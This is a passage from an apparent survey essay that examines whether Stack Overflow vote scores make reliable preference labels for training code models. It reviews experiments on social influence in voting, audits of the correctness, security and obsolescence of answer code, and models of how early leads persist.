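| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | no clear change | 37% lower |

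An upvote also made a Reddit post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to the extra visibility.

Visibility may also explain why the effect of early downvotes lasted on Reddit but not in the other experiment. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment, and by default Reddit shows only the top 200 comments under a post. In a long discussion, one early downvote may be enough to hide a comment from almost everyone who would have upvoted it. An early downvote also moves a new Stack Overflow answer below the others, but on a page with three answers it can drop by two places at most.

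The averages are rough because a few very high scores dominate them. Most posts finish at 2 or below, and most comments receive no votes. The upvoted and downvoted posts still differed from the untouched ones in rank-based tests, which are less sensitive to extreme scores.

The results for comments deserve less confidence. Each comment was supposed to have an equal chance of getting an upvote, a downvote or no vote, but the groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce such uneven groups, and Glenski and Weninger do not explain the difference. The three groups of posts are nearly equal in size.

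### Scores against independent choices

These experiments show that early votes change later ones, but not how often the final ranking is wrong. A dataset builder wants to know how often people who couldn't see the scores would prefer the higher-scoring of two items.

Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018), in *GuessTheKarma*, answered this for pictures. Their online game showed players two images from the same Reddit community, with their titles, and asked which they preferred and which they thought had done better on Reddit. The guessing was meant to make the game fun. The preferences gave the researchers a standard independent of Reddit's votes, because players saw no scores and the game chose which pairs to show them. 2,660 people made 20,674 judgements, or about 50 for each of 400 pairs.

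Most players preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure rose to nearly 90% when one image came from the top 5% of its community and the other from the bottom half. Much as in Music Lab, scores distinguished great successes from ordinary posts but were little help in ranking the successes.

If the same figure applied to answers, about a third of all preference pairs would be mislabeled. Some of the mismatch comes from differences in taste, since players often disagreed with each other. The Reddit score matched the majority about 75% of the time on pairs where players largely agreed, but only about 60% where they were most divided and there was no clear majority to predict. But taste doesn't explain all of the mismatch, because the score sometimes failed to match the majority even when the players were almost unanimous.

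One of the researchers, Greg Stoddard, had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion about Reddit. He fitted a statistical model to vote counts, used it to infer each post's underlying quality, and judged the counts quite informative for posts with at least a few votes. *GuessTheKarma* points out that without an independent measure of quality, nobody can tell how well the model has to fit before the vote counts can be considered informative.

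The benefit of a wide gap does not necessarily contradict the result from *WorldPM*, where training on pairs of answers with larger score differences did not make a model better at recognising correct answers, because the two studies measured different things. Glenski and colleagues compared an image's standing with that of every other post in its community, whereas a difference of eleven votes between two Stack Overflow answers may only mean that many people visited the page.

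### From songs to code answers

The comparison with Music Lab's sorted list holds for some features of an answer page and breaks down for others.

| | Music Lab, second experiment | Stack Overflow answer page |
|---|---|---|
| Default order | most downloads first | highest score first |
| Count beside each item | yes | yes |
| Number of choices | 48 | usually a few |
| Starting point | all songs available at once | answers arrive one at a time |
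| Before approving | everyone must play the song | readers may run the code or not |
| Disapproval | not counted | downvotes |
| Changes to the item | none | authors and other users can edit |
| What makes it good | listeners' taste | whether it solves the problem, and taste |

The best reason to expect less distortion on Stack Overflow is that readers come with a problem to solve. A reader who tries the first answer and finds that the program still crashes has more reason to scroll down than a listener who dislikes the first song has to try another.

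Suppose that, in the earlier example, everyone for whom the first answer fails now tries the other one, and that the second attempt succeeds at the usual rate. Of 100 readers, about 54 then vote for A and 38 for B. A, the worse answer, still gets more votes, but its advantage falls from nearly 6:1 to less than 1.5:1. Having only a few answers on the page also helps, because readers don't have to scroll far to reach the last one.

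Scrolling past the top answer helps only when that answer fails. If A and B both work for everyone, readers have no reason to look past A, and the next 100 readers give 88 votes to A and 12 to B. Few of them would find out if B were faster, safer or easier to maintain.

Unlike songs in the song market, answers can also be edited. An author can fix a popular answer after someone points out a bug, or add a better method from an answer further down, so a lead that began as luck can become deserved. But the votes stay with the post through every edit. Some may have been cast for code that is no longer there, while the answer that supplied the improvement stays near the bottom with a low score.

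Other differences make the head start larger on Stack Overflow than in Music Lab. The first answer to a question can collect votes before it has any competition, whereas all 48 songs began at the same moment. Stack Overflow's rules also discourage downvotes, which could in principle correct an undeserved lead. In the experiment on news comments, users did not correct inflated ratings even though they could downvote freely.

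Some voters don't run the code. They can upvote an answer because it looks plausible, explains something well or already has 200 votes, and the site records that vote the same way as one from a programmer who spent an hour testing the answer. Votes from people who haven't tested the code are the most open to social influence, because the visible score is one of the few signs of quality these voters have.

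None of these experiments took place on Stack Exchange, so they don't show how large the effect is there. Measuring it would require data from the site itself. The experiments do suggest that a head start is most likely to affect preference pairs in which both answers work but one is better. When a broken answer has more votes than a working one, it loses some of its lead each time a reader tests it and scrolls on.

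## The case that votes measure approval rather than correct code

Stack Overflow vote totals show only how many readers approved of each answer. That would still be true if the site hid every score, shuffled the answers for each reader and removed the authors' names, although early answers would lose much of their head start and people would vote independently. But someone training a code model usually wants to know whether the code does what the question asks, and often also whether it is secure and works with current software.

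Even careful voters can upvote bad code. Suppose a programmer's Java app can't connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, a file that proves the server's identity. The programmer finds an answer with code that accepts any certificate, pastes it in, sees the error disappear, and upvotes the answer. Nobody influenced the vote, and the programmer ran the code before voting, but the app will now also connect to an attacker who impersonates the server.

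On this view, the main problem with votes is that they reflect only what voters notice. Voters can see that an explanation is clear and that an error has gone away, but they are much less likely to notice a weak cipher or a file that the program never closes. Correcting the votes for timing and position would not show which answers have these flaws.

Presentation can also change how helpful an answer seems. In an online experiment by Figl (2025), 91 people using a simulated Stack Overflow page rated code with comments as significantly more helpful than code without them. The preference is sensible because comments help people understand and adapt code, but it isn't evidence that the code works, since comments don't affect what a program does. Participants considered an answer's position and score less important. That is mild evidence against strong social influence, although people don't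 always know what sways them.

*Exploring Researchers' Interest in Stack Overflow* (Meldrum, Licorish and Savarimuthu, 2020), a review of 265 papers about the site, cites an earlier call by Anand and Ravichandran to separate an answer's quality from its popularity. Several research teams have since audited Stack Overflow code without relying on votes. They measured different things, from whether a snippet runs to whether it follows a style guide.

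### Does the code run?

Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016), in *From Query to Usable Code*, tested about three million snippets from accepted answers in an April 2014 copy of the site. They first checked whether each snippet parsed, meaning it followed the grammar of its language. Of the snippets that parsed, they then tried to compile those in Java and C# and run those in Python and JavaScript.

| Language | Snippets | Parsed | Compiled or ran |
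|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 527,774 | 76.2% | 25.6% |
| JavaScript | 816,227 | 65.9% | 20.0% |
| C# | 810,829 | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Java | 914,974 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Many of the failures behind these rates are weak evidence of poor quality, because people often answer with a fragment and expect readers to fit it into their own program. One accepted Python answer, about looking up keys in a dictionary, failed only because it used a variable that readers had to define themselves.

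A snippet that runs isn't necessarily a good answer either. The researchers read 50 randomly chosen Python snippets that ran, and only 16% answered the question correctly and completely. Most of the 50 were single words. When the researchers excluded snippets of one word or one line and drew another 50, the figure rose to 66%. Of the 17 that fell short, 12 were correct but incomplete and five were not correct. This small sample is the closest any of these audits comes to measuring whether code correctly answers the question, and the result is fairly favourable to accepted answers.

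The researchers recorded the votes for each answer they read, but they don't report whether votes and correctness were correlated. They also searched Google for 100 of the site's highest-voted Python questions and found that 30.8% of the snippets in the top results ran, compared with 25.6% of all Python snippets. Those votes were for the questions, though, so the comparison doesn't show that voters can pick the better answer.

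Voters also approve of code that doesn't compile. *Mining API Usage Scenarios from Stack Overflow* (2021) notes that users upvote examples with small syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon in Java. A programmer can fix such an error in seconds, so the upvote is reasonable.

### Misused programming interfaces

Some faults appear only after the code has been running for a while. An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions a program calls to use a library or platform, and many of these functions have rules. For example, a program that opens a file should close it.

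*Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, an early draft of a study on such rules, describes two answers about writing data to a file in Java. Both had upvotes, and the askers had accepted both. The first never closes the file. This does little harm in a short program, because the operating system closes the file when the program ends, but a long-running program can accumulate open files until it cannot open any more. The second closes the file but doesn't handle errors during writing. A voter who tried either answer in a small test would probably see the data in the file and notice nothing wrong.

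In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) looked for faults like these in 217,818 posts that used any of 100 popular Java and Android functions. They extracted common patterns of use from 380,000 GitHub projects and kept the 180 they could confirm in online documentation. They counted a post as a potential misuse if its code broke one of these patterns, for instance by leaving out an error check or calling functions in the wrong order.

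By this measure, 31% of the posts contained a potential misuse. The rate was 29% among posts that the asker had accepted or other users had upvoted, and 34% among the rest. This gap gives little help in choosing between posts. If we pick one post at random from each group, exactly one of the two will contain a potential misuse about 43% of the time. In those cases, the accepted or upvoted post will be the one without the misuse about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

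The early draft, which covered 31,801 posts, found no advantage for approved posts. It reported misuse in 51% of them and 50% of the others. Among the approved posts, it found no strong correlation between vote score and misuse. The overall rate evidently depends heavily on which posts and patterns the researchers include, but the gap between approved and other posts was small both times.

The automated check also overstates the danger. Two of the researchers read 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program if someone reused the code unchanged. At that rate, about 22% of all posts contain a harmful misuse, not counting any that the tool missed. Some answers may also have left out error handling deliberately to keep an example short.

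### Insecure answers

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) started with 25,855 Java snippets that appeared to use security functions. They used software to find groups of near-identical snippets, then read all 8,690 snippets in those groups. They labelled code insecure if it matched any item on a fixed list, such as trusting every certificate or using a broken hash function or an encryption key written into the program. This gave them 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

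The scores did not separate secure from insecure answers. The insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5, but a rank-based test showed no difference (p = 0.97). A few very popular insecure answers probably raised the average.

| Topic | Insecure answers | Average score, secure | Average score, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (SSL/TLS) | 70% | 7 | 18 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 |
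| Symmetric encryption | 46% | 5 | 7 |
| Hashing | 29% | 5 | 14 |
| Asymmetric encryption | 6% | 5 | 8 |

Insecure answers had a higher average in every topic, but the difference was statistically significant only for random numbers (p = 0.04). That topic makes up just 2% of the answers, and with five topics tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Acceptance was no better as a guide. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones.

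Chen and colleagues suggest that many people upvote insecure connection code because it is simple and makes the error message go away. The largest group of insecure snippets consisted of 32 near-identical examples of such code. Askers had accepted 13 of the answers containing them. Only one answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, and only six had a comment about the vulnerability.

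Insecure code can still be correct in the narrow sense of doing what the question asks. One user posted two almost identical answers about encryption, one with a secure setting and one with an insecure one, because the askers had requested different settings. Both would pass an ordinary test of whether the code encrypts and decrypts a message. A developer who wants a model to prefer secure code therefore needs security labels as well as test results, and votes don't supply those labels.

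The sample isn't representative of all security answers because it contains only code that appears at least twice on the site, and those answers tend to come from pages with more views. The team also counted an answer as insecure if even one of its labelled snippets was insecure.

### Answers that go out of date

When a software update breaks a good answer, the answer keeps its score.

*An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found 52,177 answers with comments that used words such as "deprecated" or "outdated". In a random sample checked by hand, about 75% of the answers were obsolete, and the comments on the rest used the words for some other reason. The most common causes of obsolescence were changes to third-party libraries (31.7%) and to programming languages (30.9%).

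Most of these answers were probably already obsolete when they were posted, since someone pointed out the problem within 24 hours in 58.4% of cases. The share may be lower among all obsolete answers, because new answers attract attention and an answer that goes out of date years later may never get a comment.

This method probably misses many obsolete answers. *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?* cites an audit by Zhou and colleagues that found deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise people to stop using, in 86 of 200 accepted answers. The deprecation was acknowledged on Stack Overflow for only three of the 86.

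Even when a comment identified the problem, people seldom fixed it. In a sample of 669 answers that the team had confirmed as obsolete, users updated 20.5% and added a newer answer for 6.3%, taking 118 days on average.

The team didn't compare obsolescence with votes, so these findings don't establish how the two are related. They report that 44.1% of the flagged answers were accepted answers, but this means little without knowing what share of comparable answers are accepted. Accepted answers also probably get more readers who might leave a comment.

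Nearly two-thirds (63.8%) of the answers confirmed as obsolete still worked for people with older software, while the rest no longer worked. An obsolete answer may therefore be right for a question about an old version, but only a label that takes the version into account could reflect that.

Readers also see the comments on an answer, which a preference pair leaves out. In 44.8% of the confirmed cases, a comment supplied an updated solution. *Mining API Usage Scenarios from Stack Overflow* reports that developers treat a code example and its comments together as a form of documentation. Some people may therefore upvote an outdated answer because a comment below it solved their problem. A dataset built only from the text of answers would keep those upvotes without the correction that may explain them.

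### Style violations and acceptance

In *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches*, Licorish, Woodford and colleagues (2025) checked 50,717 Java snippets from 2014 to 2016 with three tools that detect violations of programming rules. They found almost 780,000 violations, or about 15 per snippet. More than two-thirds concerned readability, and only 75 concerned security.

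A program can violate these rules and still calculate the right value. One performance rule, for example, flags an inefficient way of creating a number. High violation counts should also be compared with a baseline. Meldrum and colleagues cite work by Nikolaidis and others in which Java snippets from Stack Overflow had, overall, a lower density of inefficient code than the projects that used them.

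Licorish and colleagues measured how votes relate to violations with Kendall's τ, which compares every snippet with every other:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Between vote score and readability violations, τ was −0.13. Ignoring ties, the higher-scoring snippet therefore had fewer readability violations in about 56 or 57 of every 100 pairs. For violations of reliability and programming rules, τ was −0.09.

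Snippet length may explain most of even this weak relationship. Longer snippets have more room for violations and came from answers with slightly lower scores. In a regression that controlled for length, vote score had almost no effect on the number of violations.

Acceptance had no meaningful relationship with cleaner code (τ = −0.01 for both kinds of violation). The paper's statement that accepted answers "tended to score higher" refers to their vote scores, which had a correlation of 0.34 with acceptance.

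That correlation appears to contradict an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers*, Omondiagbe, Licorish and MacDonell (2019) trained two models to predict which answers askers had accepted, using 249,588 posts from the same three years. Both models were right about 71% of the time. Vote score had a weight of only about 0.05, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 for code length, and the researchers concluded that votes did not influence acceptance.

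The weights don't justify such a strong conclusion. A low weight means vote score added little to a model that already had many other features. Raw scores are also awkward for this task, because 20 votes may be the highest total on one page and the lowest on another. The models had each page's view count, which could correct for some of this, but they didn't have an answer's rank on its own page.

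The correlation of 0.34 doesn't prove that votes identify good answers either. Stack Overflow still pinned accepted answers to the top in those years, so being accepted may have gained an answer extra votes.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The audits that relate votes to quality pool answers from many questions, but a preference pair compares two answers to the same question. The two comparisons can give opposite results. This table shows two invented cases with the same vote scores. Answers A and B are on a page that many people visit, and C and D are on one that few do. Each answer is run on ten tests.

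| Invented answer | Vote score | Tests passed, case 1 | Tests passed, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common question, A | 64 | 7 | 7 |
| Common question, B | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| Rare question, C | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Rare question, D | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In case 1, the better answer has more votes on both pages, so a dataset builder would get two correct preference pairs. But across all four answers, the correlation between votes and tests passed is zero, because the common question gets more votes from its larger number of visitors and its answers are worse on average. Someone who audited the pooled answers would wrongly conclude that the votes were useless for making pairs.

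In case 2, the worse answer has more votes on both pages, so both preference pairs are wrong. The pooled correlation is still 0.57 because the common question now has better answers on average. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the votes were a good source of labels.

This problem affects the security audit, where pages with insecure answers averaged about 36,600 views, almost twice the 18,700 for pages with secure ones. Insecure answers could have a higher average score because they deal with more common problems, even if secure answers usually score higher when both kinds appear on the same page. The pooled scores are not enough to tell whether they do. The rates of API misuse have the same limitation, so the 56% calculated from them is not an estimate of how often preference pairs are right.

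The audit does include one example from a single page, where someone asked for a simple way to encrypt text in Java. In 2011 the accepted answer recommended DES, an insecure method. Comments later pointed out the weakness, and a secure answer appeared in 2013. The insecure answer had a two-year start, so both its early visibility and voters' inability to see the fault could have favoured it.

A fault can also be common on the site without distorting many preference pairs. If both answers to a question disable certificate checks, choosing either as the winner doesn't teach a reward model whether disabling them is good or bad. The label does harm when only the higher-voted answer has the fault. But a model trained to imitate answers can learn the fault from any answer that contains it.

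Votes are probably a better signal of visible faults when comparing answers on the same page than the pooled results suggest. Readers of a page have the same problem and can compare the answers, so they will notice if one crashes immediately. An improvement is less likely for a weak cipher or a file left open, because these readers are just as unlikely to notice those faults.

Most of these audits may also be out of date, because they used data from 2017 or earlier and both answers and scores can change. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier studies of Stack Overflow code with more recent data, and four gave significantly different results.

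No published study appears to have run competing answers to the same questions against tests and compared the results with the answers' votes. The most useful figure would be how often the passing answer has the higher score when one answer passes and the other fails. The *WorldPM* results on code suggest that this figure is above 50%, but they don't show whether it is closer to 55% or 95%. Python would be the easiest language to start with because many more of its snippets run without repairs.

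## When a better answer overtakes an early leader

A better answer posted late starts with fewer votes than the early leader and may or may not overtake it. The outcome depends on how clearly readers prefer the better answer and how strongly they favour whichever one is ahead. People who trust votes expect the better answer to catch up once enough readers have compared the two, while people who see vote counts as a record of early visibility expect the leader to stay ahead.

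### Popularity with no quality at all

The simplest model of cumulative advantage, Pólya's urn, does not include quality. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. In terms of votes, answers A and B start with one vote each, and every new voter picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far.

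The first three votes are easy to work out by hand:

- All three go to A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.
- The order A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A also come to 1/12 each, so A gets exactly two votes with probability 1/4.
- By symmetry, A gets one vote with probability 1/4 and none with probability 1/4.

The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves that every possible count is equally likely after any number of draws. In the long run, A's share settles at a fixed value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

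On a page that worked like this, the first few votes would largely determine A's eventual share. A might settle at 90% in one run and 30% in another with the same two answers. The share would still look trustworthy because it would be stable within each run. If A had 90% of the votes after 1,000 readers, it would have close to 90% after 2,000.

A head start makes the result less random but no fairer. If answer A starts with *a* votes and answer B with one, A ends up ahead with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵃ, which follows from the general formula in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007). A's chance of ending up ahead is 75% if it starts with two votes to one, and 97% if it starts with five to one.

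Sorting by votes can produce the same arbitrariness even if nobody looks at the counts. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) models users who respond only to an item's position in a list sorted by past choices. In this model, the order eventually stops changing, and every order is equally likely to be the final one.

Even a slight pull in the other direction changes the urn's long-run behaviour. Suppose each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. Pemantle explains that the share of each colour then tends to one half, whatever happened early on. But halving a typical imbalance takes roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many draws, so the long-run result can be of no use for a page that gets a few dozen votes.

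### Choosing between two answers

In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) used questions with objectively correct answers to study how people weigh quality against position. They paid about 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to answer ten questions each, such as how many dots a picture contained or how much larger one shape was than another.

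One group of 596 people typed in their own estimates. The other two groups chose the better of two randomly generated answers, shown one above the other in random order. The 586 people in the control group knew nothing about the order. The 587 in the social influence group read a false statement that the top answer was the most popular.

People in the control group chose the top answer 52% of the time. With the false label, this rose to 59%.

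Burghardt and colleagues explain these choices with a model that has three parts:

1. With probability r, a person picks at random, so each answer gets half of these votes.
2. Otherwise, with probability p, the person picks the top answer regardless of quality.
3. Everyone else compares the answers and picks the better one with probability s.

In the experiment, s is the chance that a person's unspoken estimate is closer to the better answer than to the worse one. The researchers calculated it from the first group's estimates. An s of 0.5 means the answers are equally good, and an s of 1 means every unbiased reader prefers the same one.

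Putting the parts together gives the better answer's share of new votes in each place:

On top: r/2 + (1 − r)[p + (1 − p)s]

In second place: r/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)s

The difference between the two is p(1 − r), the value of being first.

The best fit was r = 0.28 and p = 0.05 for the control group, and r = 0.08 and p = 0.21 for the social influence group, so the label made people choose at random less often and choose the top answer more often. With these values, the model predicts that the top answer gets 52% of the choices in the control group and 60% in the social influence group, averaged over all pairs, which is close to the observed shares.

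### The threshold

A better answer in second place catches up for certain only if it attracts more than half of the new votes from there:

r/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)s > 1/2

Subtracting r/2 from both sides gives

(1 − r)(1 − p)s > (1 − r)/2

and dividing by (1 − r)(1 − p) gives

s > 1 / (2(1 − p))

Random votes drop out because they split evenly. They slow the race down without changing who is favoured to win it. The threshold depends only on p, which varied a good deal between tasks:

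| Setting | p | The better answer is sure to win if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| "Most popular" label, comparing lengths and areas | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| "Most popular" label, all questions | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| "Most popular" label, counting dots | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Hypothetical | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a better answer cannot overtake the early leader, however large its quality advantage. This could happen on a Stack Overflow page if half of its voters stop at the first working answer.

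### Ten votes behind

In this example, p = 0.21 and r = 0.08, the values for all questions with the label, and the worse answer already leads by ten votes when the better one arrives.

| Unbiased readers who prefer the better answer | Its share of new votes in second place | Its share on top |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (s = 0.60) | 47.6% | 66.9% |
| 70% (s = 0.70) | 54.9% | 74.2% |

When six in ten unbiased readers prefer the better answer (s = 0.60), it still falls about five votes further behind the early leader with every 100 votes cast. If it had been posted first, it would have taken two-thirds of the votes and kept the lead. Posting order therefore decides the label on this preference pair.

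A better answer that has fallen behind can still catch up by chance. If the gap is modeled as a random walk, the better answer has a 91% probability of ever drawing level from one vote behind, 38% from ten votes behind, and practically none from 200. Burghardt and colleagues ran simulations with nearly the same values, giving the worse answer a head start of 0, 10 or 200 votes. When the two answers were close in quality, the worse one often still led after 20,000 votes, even without a head start.

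At s = 0.70, the better answer is certain to win eventually. It gains about 9.8 votes on the leader for every 100 cast, so erasing a ten-vote lead takes about 100 total votes on average.

Few pages get that many upvotes. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 9.5 upvotes per answer in a sample of 97,646 Stack Overflow questions. With 3.8 answers per question, that is about 36 upvotes per page. Most pages have fewer, because a few very popular answers raise the average (the standard deviation is 61.6). The sample excludes questions with only one answer or no clear leader.

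Given 36 more votes, the better answer in the s = 0.70 example would catch up only about 23% of the time. Otherwise, a dataset builder who downloaded the page would still label the worse answer as better. For most pairs of answers, then, the number of votes limits the better answer's chance of catching up more than the threshold does.

### The evidence for self-correction

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that crowds usually recover from a bad start. He points out that a worse option can keep its lead permanently only if it continues to attract at least as large a share of new choices as it already holds. Even when popularity strongly influences people, the option's share of new choices can be smaller than that.

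In his example, only 15% of people would choose an option on their own, but 95% of early choosers happened to pick it. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and the crowd's, about 55% of them choose it. That is still a majority, but once there are as many later choosers as early ones, the option's overall share has fallen to 75%. The next people see a smaller lead, so fewer of them choose the option, and the lead keeps shrinking.

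Van de Rijt found this pattern in six earlier studies. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s, people heard several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. They repeated it 37% of the time when everyone before them had agreed, and 9% of the time when one person had dissented. In seven of the eight worlds with Music Lab's sorted list, later downloads were more closely linked to quality than earlier ones. Even in the market with the inverted ranking, where most songs never regained their places, better songs were closing the gap when the experiment ended.

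None of those studies ran long enough to show a full recovery, so Van de Rijt ran one that did. Its 5,068 participants made 27,859 choices across seven pairs of items, including wallpaper designs, pieces of music and ideas for protecting the environment. He picked pairs whose items were hard to choose between. In a control group that saw no counts, between 59% and 69% preferred the more popular item of each pair.

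The main group saw false starting totals that gave the less popular item about 93% of the votes, such as 100 to 7. The first 100 people chose that item about half the time, and the next 100 chose it somewhat less often. After that, most people chose the better item, and it eventually took the lead in all seven pairs.

This is strong evidence that a displayed count, even a very lopsided one, is seldom enough to keep a worse option ahead. But recovery took many choices because the false leads were about 90 to 130 votes. If 60% of people choose the better item, it gains 20 votes on the worse one per 100 choices, so it needs at least 450 choices to erase even the smallest of those leads. A lead of ten votes would take about 50 choices to erase. A busy Stack Overflow page can get that many, but the average page gets fewer.

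### Hard questions stay wrong

Van de Rijt later found a limit to self-correction in experiments with Vincenz Frey. People answered two-option questions one after another, and some groups could see the earlier answers. According to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from the European University Institute, groups of 100 eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones a mistaken early majority remained after 100 people had answered.

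The appendix to Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* gives a model that accounts for this. If 51% of people would get a question right on their own, a group under moderate social influence can settle with either 87% or 16% of people choosing correctly, depending on how it started. If 70% would be right on their own, only the correct outcome is stable at the same strength of influence.

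The appendix also describes eight laboratory sessions, each with 25 questions that most people answered correctly when working alone. Groups that couldn't see earlier answers reached a correct majority about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for groups that could. In the online groups of 100, people followed earlier answers more closely as answers accumulated, which would make a long-standing lead harder to reverse.

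### Where the two accounts meet

Burghardt and van de Rijt both find that a clearly better option can recover when another option gets an early lead. In both Burghardt's model and van de Rijt's later work, the outcome is uncertain when the options are similar in quality. They disagree about how often an early lead lasts mainly because they tested different kinds of early advantage.

Van de Rijt randomised the order of the two items on the screen, so his false leader had a higher count but no better position. A higher count has less influence as the gap narrows, but first place gives the same advantage whether an answer leads by one vote or by 100. A challenger that closes most of the gap therefore gets no help from its position until it moves to the top.

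Stack Overflow gives its leading answers both advantages. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) simulated a market of 50 songs 400 times. Sorting by downloads turned some average songs into hits, and in some runs the best song got very few downloads.

Van de Rijt accepts that position and exposure can matter. In an extra version of his experiment, people learned of an item only if one of two earlier participants had chosen it. When both had chosen the same item, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The worse item kept its lead in two of the seven pairs, including the pair of environmental ideas, where 69% of the control group had preferred the trailing idea. He expects sorted lists to do much less harm, because people can still reach everything on them.

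How far down the page people read may therefore matter more than how much the score influences them. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) presents a model in which people choose the best of the items they inspect. If they inspect two or more, picked without regard to popularity, the final ranking matches quality exactly, but if they inspect only one, every final ranking is equally likely. Stack Overflow readers who stop at the first working answer are closer to the one-item case.

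### From dots to code

We shouldn't assume that p is also 0.21 on Stack Overflow. Burghardt's participants earned the same whether they chose well or badly, so they had little reason to resist the top answer. Programmers need code that works and can test it by running it, which should raise s and lower p. But they may have to scroll to find the second answer, which raises p.

Participants also had to pick one of two answers, whereas Stack Overflow readers can upvote several or none. Burghardt and colleagues say their model needs testing with more options and on more realistic tasks.

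Burghardt and van de Rijt define the better answer differently. Burghardt's questions had correct answers, and the crowd's average estimate was usually close to them. Van de Rijt treats as better whichever item most people choose when they can't see the counts. For code, self-correction in van de Rijt's sense would bring back the answer that readers prefer on their own, which could have a security flaw they don't notice. More votes would then strengthen the wrong label. Frey and van de Rijt found that following the crowd can help in such cases. On questions that most people got wrong by themselves, groups of 100 reached a correct majority 30% of the time when they could see earlier answers, and 9% when they could not.

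## How much position, timing and reputation move votes on Stack Exchange

Whether a better answer can overtake an early leader depends on how strongly readers favour whatever is at the top. The experiments that measured this preference used dots, songs and wallpaper. Stack Exchange's records are more relevant, but they mix the effects of position and quality. Researchers have tried to separate the two with statistical methods, a change to the site's software, and imitations of the page.

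### Patterns in 23 million votes

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, examined 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. They used twelve features, including an answer's score, age, length and place on the page, to predict which answer would receive the next vote, and fitted a separate model for each number of answers on a page, from 2 to 20.

An answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the answers predicted votes best, and both became more important as the number of answers grew. The author's reputation and the answer's existing score mattered little. But answers with higher scores appear higher on the page, so the effects of score and position are hard to separate in a model.

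Good answers also tend to move up the page, so an answer's position could predict its votes without causing any of them. Burghardt and colleagues argue that if position only reflected quality, it would not become more important on pages with more answers. This argument isn't decisive, because those pages usually have more votes too, which may rank the answers by quality more accurately.

Their result on acceptance is stronger evidence of influence. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker accepted it than before. The answer's text had usually not changed, but it now had a green check mark and, under the rules of the time, appeared at the top.

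### Late answers to Android questions

Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow*, studied 59,398 answers to 3,323 questions about Android. They measured each answer's share of the votes by dividing its score by the total score of all answers to the same question, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this share and various features. Like Kendall's τ, this correlation is negative when answers higher on one measure tend to be lower on the other.

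| Feature of the answer | Correlation with share of votes |
|---|---|
| Delay after the question | −0.50 |
| Author's reputation | 0.41 |
| Author's gold badges | 0.31 |
| Number of code blocks | 0.26 |
| Number of words | 0.19 |

Delay had the strongest relationship with votes, but several processes could produce it. One is that early answers have had longer to collect votes. Suppose one answer dates from 2010 and another from 2020, and each gains ten votes a year. By 2024 they have 140 and 40, so the older answer has 78% of the votes even though readers like both equally.

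Experts may also answer faster. Burghardt and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the first people to answer on Stack Overflow tend to have higher reputations than those who answer later. If they also write better answers, early answers get more votes because of their quality. Position bias would produce the same correlation between answering early and getting votes, by keeping early answers at the top.

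Part of the correlation between delay and vote share may come from pooling questions with different numbers of answers, rather than from how people vote. Suppose one question has four answers, all posted on the first day and each with 25% of the votes, and another has twenty answers posted over ten years, each with 5%. Delay makes no difference within either question, but when the two are pooled, late answers have smaller shares. Calculating the correlation separately for each question would avoid this problem.

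The figure for reputation is also hard to interpret, because upvotes on an answer raise its author's reputation. Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge that reputation could be both a cause and an effect of upvotes, and they make no causal claims.

The Android study included only questions with at least 50 upvotes, which had about 18 answers each. Questions in the Stack Overflow sample used by Rosset and colleagues averaged 3.8 answers, even after excluding those with a single answer. The Android study therefore leaves out typical questions, which have few answers and few visitors. A late answer to one of these has fewer competitors, but it may never get enough readers to catch up in votes.

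### A substitute for random assignment

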